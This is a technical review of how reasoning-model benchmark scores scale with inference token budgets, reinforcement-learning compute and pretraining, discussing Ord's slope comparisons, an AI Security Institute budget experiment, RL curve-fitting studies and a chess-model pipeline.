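Both methods add reasoning training first and longer answers second. The result could be very different in the opposite order, because reasoning training makes the longer answers useful. The table gives the points gained over 3.5 Sonnet on MATH Level 5, with x for the case neither analysis measured.

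| | Same length as 3.5 Sonnet | About 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 0 | x |
| With reasoning training | 6 | 34 |

Ord's calculation counts training first, giving it 6 of the 34 points and length the other 28. If length is counted first, it gets however many points 3.5 Sonnet would gain from writing 30 times as much, and training gets the rest. If 3.5 Sonnet would gain nothing, training gets all 34 points. The two orders agree only if it would gain 28, which would mean that it could use the extra tokens as well as 3.7 Sonnet does. That is unlikely, given that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to continue for longer.

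The share of the gain credited to longer answers could therefore be anywhere from nothing to 82% on the same data. Averaging the two orders, which is only a conventional compromise, gives training 20 points and length 14 when x is zero. Ord accepts that RL teaches the model to use longer reasoning, but counts those 28 points under length because the company pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

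The choice of order matters less for a developer with a particular decision to make. If the company already has 3.7 Sonnet, it can compare settings to see how much extra tokens raise the score. If it has only 3.5 Sonnet and is deciding whether to do reasoning training, the relevant gain is 34 − x, since without the training it could get only x from longer answers. Under either split, if the two models share a base, none of the 34 points came from additional pretraining.

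## One model run with different amounts of inference

Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5 Sonnet mixes the effect of longer answers with the effect of new training. Running one finished model at several token budgets avoids this problem, because its parameters and the compute spent on pretraining, mid-training and RL stay the same. If the score rises from 40% to 60%, the whole gain comes from inference, and training compute could not have predicted it.

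### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of these experiments usually put inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The gap between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens is as wide as the gap between 10,000 and 100,000. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score costs a constant multiple of compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

The slope b is the number of points gained from ten times as many tokens. Ord's rule of thumb in *How Well Does RL Scale?* is that 100 times as much inference often takes a model from about 20% to about 80%. That is 60 points over two tenfold increases, so b is 30, and each doubling adds about 9 points. A model that scores 20% with 1,000 tokens per question would need 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 80%. The first 30 points take 9,000 extra tokens and the next 30 take 90,000, although the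 slope is the same throughout.

Ord took the rule from OpenAI's AIME chart for o1 and found similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on the first version of ARC-AGI. The rule, like any straight line fitted to benchmark scores, holds only in the middle of the S-shaped curve. Ord adds that some models' scores level off below 80% on some benchmarks, and that others have different, often shallower, slopes. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only about 19 points per tenfold increase in inference on MATH Level 5.

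A straight line on a log-x chart isn't evidence of clever reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that brute force produces much the same line for scores between 20% and 80%. In the brute-force experiments, researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

Comparing the curves of two models is more informative. If the newer model's curve lies further left, that model reaches the same scores with a constant fraction of the inference. A steeper curve or a higher plateau is a bigger advance, because the benefit grows with the amount of inference or extends to problems that no amount could solve before. These comparisons require testing both models over overlapping ranges of inference. In OpenAI's chart of o3's results on ARC-AGI, o3's low setting used more than 10 times as much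 inference as o1's low setting, and its high setting more than 1,000 times as much. The chart therefore couldn't show how much better o3 was with equal inference.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a large experiment with overlapping budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of models from both Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared earlier in this report. Of the other three, TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real software, and HealthBench of medical questions whose answers are graded against criteria written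 by doctors.

Every model ran in the same software, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. No model can take in that much text at once, so whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if a separate model detected repeated equivalent answers.

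Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended once an answer was fully correct.

The table shows the gain from the typical published budget to the largest one tested, averaged over the six models. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest. The last column is the overall gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

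| Benchmark | Budget, typical → tested | Gain in points | With feedback | Without feedback | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

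TerminalBench gained nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks small because its budget rose by only 37%. AISI's follow-up article, *More compute, more capability*, uses a baseline of 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the table are therefore small partly because the usual budgets for these tests are already large.

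All five slopes are far below the 30 points in Ord's rule. The FrontierMath figure is also very uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems from that benchmark, so each problem is worth about 8 points, and the gain varied among models by about as much as the average gain. The problems were public, and the newer models may have seen some in training.

The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall.

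Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit more than once added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. A programmer can get similar feedback by running tests, but someone with an open scientific question usually can't, so the score with feedback is a poor guide to performance on such questions.

The budgets are also only a rough measure of compute, because they count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 steps take about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps take 16 million. Five times as many steps therefore take about 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the count includes the growing history again at every step. Software can store and reuse its earlier processing of that history, so the computation probably grows more slowly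 than the token count. Applying the usual inference rule to these totals would overstate the compute.

### Where the curves flatten

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as flat if its slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all six had flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model flattened before 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, every model except Opus 4.6 had flattened by 5 million tokens.

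Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving at the limit both with and without feedback, while Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. Chance could easily produce these differences, because a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase is a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling, or one or two extra successes in 500 runs.

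A curve can be flat because the model didn't use the extra tokens. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, 92 to 100% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Most of these models had stopped producing new ideas long before the budget ran out. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all their tokens, which is consistent with scores there still rising at the limit.

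The result also depends on how the inference is divided. McFadyen and colleagues calculated success rates for ten shorter runs that together used as much inference as one long run, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On HealthBench, where success meant a score above the median, the rate rose from 50% to 78%. It rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Extra inference can therefore raise HealthBench scores substantially even though longer runs barely help. Turning this gain into better advice for a patient would still require a way to pick the best of the ten answers.

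Dividing the token budget among several runs helps only when each run has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, compared with 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the largest budget.

### Newer models and the measured pace of progress

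At the largest budgets, newer models scored higher on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made little difference. They also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens. On the other three benchmarks, the gains were similar. These patterns come from only six models, so they are not precise estimates.

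Most of the improvement came from solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the chance of solving a task of average difficulty in at least two runs rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 10 on HealthBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Token savings were less consistent. On tasks they could solve, the newest models used about half as many tokens as the oldest on HealthBench, a third fewer on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

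The experiment can't show which stage of training made newer models better at using large budgets. GPT-5.2 may have a different base model from GPT-5, and Anthropic does not disclose how much compute went into each version of Opus. Better pretraining could therefore account for some of the improvement.

If newer models gain more from large budgets, the measured speed of progress also depends on the budget. AISI tested this using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend AISI fitted to models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

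A trend that is 60% steeper has a doubling time about 63% as long (1 ÷ 1.6). AISI had earlier estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. From that baseline, the larger budget would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period, but the difference is large for a setting that evaluators choose themselves.

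AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks on which new models would otherwise show the most progress. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this is different from what people usually mean by inference scaling. A bigger job takes more work for both people and models, and the model's cost can remain a constant fraction of what a person would charge. In the stricter sense, inference scaling means using more tokens than a model needs to do the job once, in order to improve its chances of success, and this has diminishing returns. AISI's result probably includes both effects, so it doesn't show that every extra token makes a model reason better.

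### Why accuracy saturates in studies of open models

Studies of open models often find that longer reasoning soon stops helping. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 models on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond. As the estimated FLOP used per question increased, accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. This happened at less than 10^16 FLOP on easy tests such as GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and at higher compute on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Prucs and colleagues conclude that extra inference can't make up for a model's basic limits.

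The data are weak evidence for that conclusion because nearly every point is a different model. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS models appear at several reasoning settings. The levelling-off mostly shows that models using more compute per question aren't much more accurate than those using less, and these models also differ in size and training. Many models are also close to the maximum score on GSM8K.

Experiments that vary a single model's inference budget give stronger evidence, though their results differ widely. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 stopped rising at 256 thinking tokens, while many attempts on AIME never reached a conclusion at any budget. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best budget on MATH-500 was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.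 These results fit the general pattern that harder problems benefit from longer reasoning, but they don't support a universal limit.

Some curves are flat because changing the budget barely changed what the model did. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K problems with prompts that asked it to think for up to 256 or 1,024 tokens. The model used an average of 433 and 735 tokens, respectively. Its actual token use rose by only 70% when the requested limit quadrupled, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about what four times as much reasoning would do.

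Long reasoning can also look harmful when it isn't, because models write more on hard problems, which they would often get wrong anyway. For example, *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was right 54% of the time when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of their models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, which could also be because harder problems took more compute.

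*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the two explanations by following groups of unfinished answers as the budget grows. In its analysis of majority votes, accuracy within the same groups rose by 12 points, but a change in the mix of answers still unfinished lowered the average by 12 points and hid the improvement. On the harder MATH problems, the models replaced an early correct answer with a wrong final one only about 3% of the time, so real harm was uncommon.

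*Concise-9B* (2026) helps explain how larger token budgets can raise accuracy even though longer answers are less often right. In the study, Qwen3.5-9B answered the same hard problems several times. When one of two answers to a problem was right and the other wrong, the shorter one was right in 60% of cases. Yet accuracy on those problems kept rising as the budget grew to 32,000 tokens and beyond, because a larger budget lets the slow attempts finish. A limit that cuts answers off and a model that wanders can both lower the score, but they need different remedies.

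AISI's setup differs from these studies in ways that favour continued gains. On its hardest tasks, a model can run code, check the result and change its approach, while models in the open-model studies mostly produce one chain of thought and one answer. AISI's summaries also let a run continue past the amount of text the model can hold, which is where Prucs and colleagues stopped. Scores also have much more room to improve on FrontierMath than on GSM8K. On HealthBench, which offered no tools, scores levelled off almost immediately even in AISI's setup.

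The models' age may also matter. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained from longer reasoning only up to about the maximum length used in their RL training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that length, a change Tillman dates to the past year and thinks may be limited to some domains. This would explain why the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early on FrontierMath and those of their successors didn't. This is hard to test because developers rarely publish how long their models' training tasks were.

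### Very long runs

Gains can continue for a very long time but become too small to justify the extra tokens. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. These problems have no perfect solution, so an agent can keep improving its score. Liu and colleagues compared progress across problems using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

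Repeated independent attempts provide an exact standard for this measure. Suppose one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, all equally good on average. Any of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n ÷ (n + m), which is odds of n to m. Its lead is therefore

Elo lead = 400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m)

Making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points, whatever the problem, so brute force appears on a logarithmic chart as a straight line with that slope.

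All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At smaller budgets, several gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in tokens, so building on their earlier work was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, the gains of all four had fallen below 400 points per tenfold increase in the combined results. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions. Expert human contestants in a programming contest, unlike the agents, improved faster as time went on, and they overtook the agents within days.

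### Reporting a curve instead of one score

These results are the main argument for publishing a curve of score against inference compute. If the curve is still rising when a test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The ranking of two models can also change as the budget grows, which a single score would not show. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing different generations at matched budgets over a wide range, and stating how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets. But of the 61 published sources they checked for their seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not say how many submissions they allowed.

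Scores at low inference budgets show the performance most people will get. Scores at high budgets show what a well-funded user could get, and may also be an early sign of what will become affordable as costs fall.

The main drawback of testing a model at several budgets is the compute required. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some tests of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. It introduces a tool that saves compute by stopping when an estimate is precise or stable enough and continuing where it is still uncertain. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget scores from runs with smaller budgets and to find the smallest budget at which a model has stopped solving additional tasks. If evaluators can test at only one budget, publishing it with the score would at least let readers avoid comparing a model that had 64,000 tokens with one that had 5 million.

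## Experiments that scale reinforcement learning on a fixed base

Testing one finished model at several token budgets isolates the effect of inference. A similar experiment can isolate the effect of RL by training from one base model, keeping the limit on answer length fixed, and recording the score as training goes on. If the score follows a regular curve, RL compute might predict some of the score differences that pretraining compute does not now explain.

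*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of this kind. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times what DeepSeek disclosed for R1's reasoning training, and ran on newer chips.

### How each update works

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on worked solutions. Each update worked as described earlier for DeepSeek-R1. The model generated 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, or 768 answers in all, and the update made the answers that scored above their problem's average more likely.

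In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and the other 16 updated the model. Generation continues during updates to keep all the GPUs busy, so an answer may come from a version of the model that is several updates old. The training formula corrects for this by weighting each token by the newer model's probability for it divided by the older model's. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. A cap keeps any single token from dominating the update, and the exact form of the cap matters.

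### Fitting the curve

Every 100 updates, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. They fitted the results with

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. A high B and a low C_mid both mean faster progress towards the same ceiling. This is the S-shaped curve used earlier for benchmark scores, with B as the steepness.

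The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Using only the first 50,000, the fit gave A = 64.5%, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The share of the total gain that the model should have made by 50,000 hours is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + (10,909 ÷ 50,000)^1.70) = 1 ÷ 1.075 ≈ 93%

and the same calculation for 100,000 hours gives 98%. The measured scores stayed close to the predicted curve all the way.

This was an accurate forecast but not a demanding one. The second half of the run had only about 5% of the gain left to make, which is at most 3 points. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so simply predicting no further improvement would have been nearly as good. The published parameters show that the other long extrapolations also began late in the curve:

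| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% → 97% |
| 8B model, larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% → 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout (17B active) | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% → 98% |

More usefully, the S-curve identified the ceiling from the first half of the longest run. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining loss, to the same data. It predicted that the score would eventually reach 100%, or 74% when they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases. A developer using the S-curve could have known halfway through that the remaining 50,000 GPU-hours would raise the score very little.

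*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives this shape from a simple model in which RL mainly changes how often a language model uses each of the strategies it already has. Learning is slow while good strategies are rare, because few answers earn a reward. It slows again once nearly every answer is right, because there is little difference between answers to learn from. The paper's data partly support this model. Across 240 questions, RL reduced the average number of distinct approaches per question from 3.2 to 2.7. But about 13% of the answers after RL used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts, which could be a new strategy or just a rare one.

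### What moves the ceiling and what only changes the speed

Some changes slow a run down at first and still leave it with a higher final score. The fits for the standard recipe and three variations show how large the effect can be:

| Setting | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (8B model, about 14,000 tokens per answer) | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |
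| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 4,242 | 71.0% |

A short trial would have favoured the standard settings over longer answers or bigger batches. Scout, by contrast, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute, so a better starting model helped more here than any of the other changes.

Computing the model's last layer more precisely also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%. Precision matters because the GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that update the model run different software, and small rounding differences between them give the same token slightly different probabilities. This distorts how much each token counts in the update.

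The form of the cap also had a large effect. In DAPO, a widely used method, a token from a good answer drops out of the update once its probability rises past the cap. CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues adopted, keeps the token but limits its weight, and it reached a much higher performance ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues found that other choices mainly affect how fast the model improves. These include how to average over answers of different lengths, how to scale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers. They also put the choice of which problems to repeat in this group, although it raised the performance ceiling in their own test.

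The division is not clear-cut, because the choices interact. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, nearly all the ceilings were within 2 points of each other. Even going back to DAPO barely changed the ceiling, though it lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. They kept the extra precision because it still helped on Scout.

Given the precision result, two developers could give the same base model the same amount of RL and finish 9 points apart because of rounding. RL compute predicts how a run with known settings will continue, but it is a much weaker basis for comparing models from companies that don't publish their settings.

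### From held-out problems to benchmarks

The fits predict scores on held-out problems much like the training problems, which is easier than predicting benchmark scores. AIME scores also rose during the longest run, but in runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while held-out scores kept rising.

The fits also assume that training stays stable. When Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, it broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that S-curves fit most of its RL runs, but for the unstable ones it has to use the highest score before the collapse as the ceiling.

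Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the forecasts on benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 updates, fitted curves to the scores, and then continued training to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute. They did the same with 5,000 coding problems added. An S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the first 200 updates almost equally well. After that, the straight line was closer to the scores for the mathematics-only run, and the S-curve was closer for the mixed run, which had begun to level off. It was often hard to tell from the early data which would fit better. The straight line can only be a local approximation, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) treats it as one.

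Both formulas predicted scores on mathematics benchmarks well but were unreliable for coding and planning. Outside mathematics, it is hard to predict even whether scores will rise or fall. The same mathematics training moved the scores of Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B in opposite directions on many other tests.

RL often raised the score for a single attempt but lowered pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is right. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A forecast based on RL compute therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

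### Dividing the budget between answers and updates

A total for RL compute also leaves out how the developer spent it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three small open models. They counted compute as the number of answers the model writes in training:

total answers = problems per update × answers per problem × updates

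Suppose a developer has enough compute to generate about a million answers (2^20) and uses 32 problems per update. The developer can make 4,096 updates with 8 answers per problem, 512 updates with 64 answers per problem, or 64 updates with 512 answers per problem.

With a small compute budget, few answers per problem and many updates work best, but the score soon levels off. As the budget grows, the best number of answers per problem rises, up to a limit. That limit was 512 on problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, and trying as many as 2,048 brought no further benefit. The limit was lower on problems that the model solved at most 6% of the time. Hard problems need more attempts to produce a success, but many of them produce none even with hundreds of attempts, so the compute does more good in extra updates on problems where the model sometimes succeeds.

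Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of generating more answers per problem to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easier set, the success rate on some problems fell from between 30 and 60% to near zero. Progress was more even across problems when the model generated more answers to each one.

This seems to conflict with Khatri and colleagues, who found that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered. But they only varied it between 8 and 32, kept the total number of answers per update constant, and expected clearer differences with much larger batches.

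The size of the problem set limits how much compute is useful. With 6,000 problems, scores on held-out problems improved up to 512 answers per problem. With 500 problems, 256 answers worked best, and at 512 the model overfitted to its training problems and its held-out score fell. In the million-answer example, each problem would get about 175 answers over the whole run in a set of 6,000, but about 2,100 in a set of 500. The S-curve can't describe a fall in the held-out score because it only rises.

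Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or write enough suitable problems for reinforcement learning (RL). RL compute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of problems, much as pretraining compute is without knowing the amount of text.

### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI's training charts cover a much wider range of compute than these experiments. Ord compared the slopes of the two panels of the o1 chart, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. The inference panel is the source of the rule of thumb given earlier, 30 points per tenfold increase. In the RL panel, AIME accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase:

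(66 − 33) ÷ 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

The later o3 chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord concludes that the RL slope is about half the inference slope, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute as in inference compute. Tripling inference compute improves accuracy about as much as increasing RL compute tenfold, and a 100-fold increase in inference compute matches a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

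Ord's last figure is rounded up. At the measured slopes, gaining 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute on the o1 chart and 7,400 times as much on the o3 chart, both still far more than 100 times.

The poor slope mattered little while RL used little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, scaling RL tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. If the two use equal amounts, the same scaling multiplies the total by 5.5.

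Ord also gives a rougher estimate of how much RL would match the jump from one whole-numbered GPT to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that this jump is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Because the RL slope is half the inference slope, that number is squared, giving a millionfold increase in RL. The estimate is very fragile, since part of the evidence for the 1,000-fold figure comes from board games and small changes in slope have huge effects. If the RL slope were two-thirds of the inference slope, the answer would be about 32,000.

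### Testing the slope

The charts in the o1 announcement had no numbers on their compute axes. Ord inferred the hundredfold range from the spacing of the marks, and a later OpenAI version with relative values confirms it. The missing absolute values don't affect the slope. A bigger uncertainty is which compute OpenAI counted, since Epoch AI could only infer that the axis of the o3 chart shows RL compute alone. It's also unclear whether the unit is FLOP or GPU-hours, and the two differed greatly for R1.

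Both RL curves use AIME. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports results on other tests but gives no compute figures. Further RL on coding raised o1's rating on the contest site CodeForces from 1,673 to 1,807. Generating many solutions and selecting among them then raised it to 2,214. These results agree with Ord's view that inference contributes more, but we can't compare slopes without knowing how much compute each step used.

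On SWE-bench Verified, an early version of o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points. If that version had ten times o1's RL compute, as the final o3 did, scores rose more steeply with RL compute than they did on AIME. But o3 may also have had a different base model from o1, so RL might not explain the whole gain.

The same problem affects Ord's comparisons between releases. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL. o3 likewise needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed one, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

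It is also unclear whether one slope can describe such a wide range. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the tenfold increase in compute centred on C_mid accounts for 75% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase for only 12%. But OpenAI's scores kept climbing over four tenfold increases. Its curve may be gentler, or OpenAI may also have added problems, allowed longer answers and improved its methods. In the second case, the slope combines the effects of compute and those other changes, and extra compute alone would raise scores less.

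Answer length is the hardest complication to remove. RL made R1-Zero's answers much longer without any reward for length. If the same happened with o1, part of the gain in the RL panel comes from extra inference, and the RL slope at a fixed length is even lower. Separating the effects of training and length requires testing several stages of training at several lengths. *T1* (2025) charts AIME 2024 accuracy this way, at five stages of training and with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. OpenAI has published nothing similar for o1 or o3.

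### Replies to Ord

One argument that the poor slope isn't permanent is based on answer length. If answers grow in proportion to the number of updates so far, each update takes more compute than the last, and total compute grows with the square of the number of updates. A hundred times the compute then gives only ten times the updates. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, this alone would halve the slope against compute. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly this way, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 updates. A developer who controlled length might get a better slope. Khatri and colleagues limited length by interrupting long answers with an instruction to finish, but they didn't test whether this changes the slope over several tenfold increases in compute.

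Ord connects the shallow slope to how little information RL gains per FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction provides. But a constant inefficiency would only shift the line sideways, so the inefficiency has to grow during training to flatten it. Longer answers would have that effect, because each still receives only one reward, and so would overfitting to too few problems. Better and larger problem sets could reduce the overfitting, and they become a better investment as RL compute gets more expensive.

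Another objection is that comparing slopes misses the main purpose of RL. Between scores of 20% and 80%, a developer can use either more RL or more inference to improve results. More inference doesn't help with problems that the earlier model couldn't solve at any token budget, and here RL may be valuable because it raises the score at which extra inference stops helping. AISI's results on FrontierMath are consistent with this, since the older models stopped improving early and the newer ones generally didn't, though better pretraining could also be responsible.

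Ord agrees that making long chains of thought useful may be RL's most important legacy, but counts the resulting gains as inference scaling, as in the analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to attribute these gains to RL training compute or inference compute.

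## Experiments that vary pretraining before reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues mostly extended RL on a single base model, so their experiments provide little evidence on whether more pretraining still raises scores after RL. To find out, researchers have to pretrain many models by different amounts and then give them all the same RL, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. The most systematic attempt so far used small models and chess.

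### A chess version of the training pipeline

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues trained models that read and write only chess moves. Chess suits this purpose because small models can play it passably and software can check every move. The models went through the same stages as a reasoning model:

1. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. These runs used between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP.
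2. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, which serves as a chain of thought.
3. In RL, the models solved puzzles with a single correct line of play. An answer earned a reward only if every move was right.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each with several amounts of pretraining, which made 36 combinations. They then described each RL run with a straight line:

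score = R + B × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here C is the RL compute in FLOP, R is the score at 10^20 FLOP, and B is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For example, if R is 30% and B is 5 points, the score is 25% at 10^19 FLOP and 20% at 10^18. The line approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve that other RL studies fit. Shen and colleagues fitted the line to scores on medium-hard puzzles, where no model was close to the maximum.

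### Pretraining loss predicts the score after RL

R depended almost entirely on the model's pretraining loss, measured on human games it had not seen. The published fits give these scores for three levels of loss:

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10^20 FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

RL widened the differences that pretraining had created, increasing the gap between the top and bottom rows from 11 points to 29.

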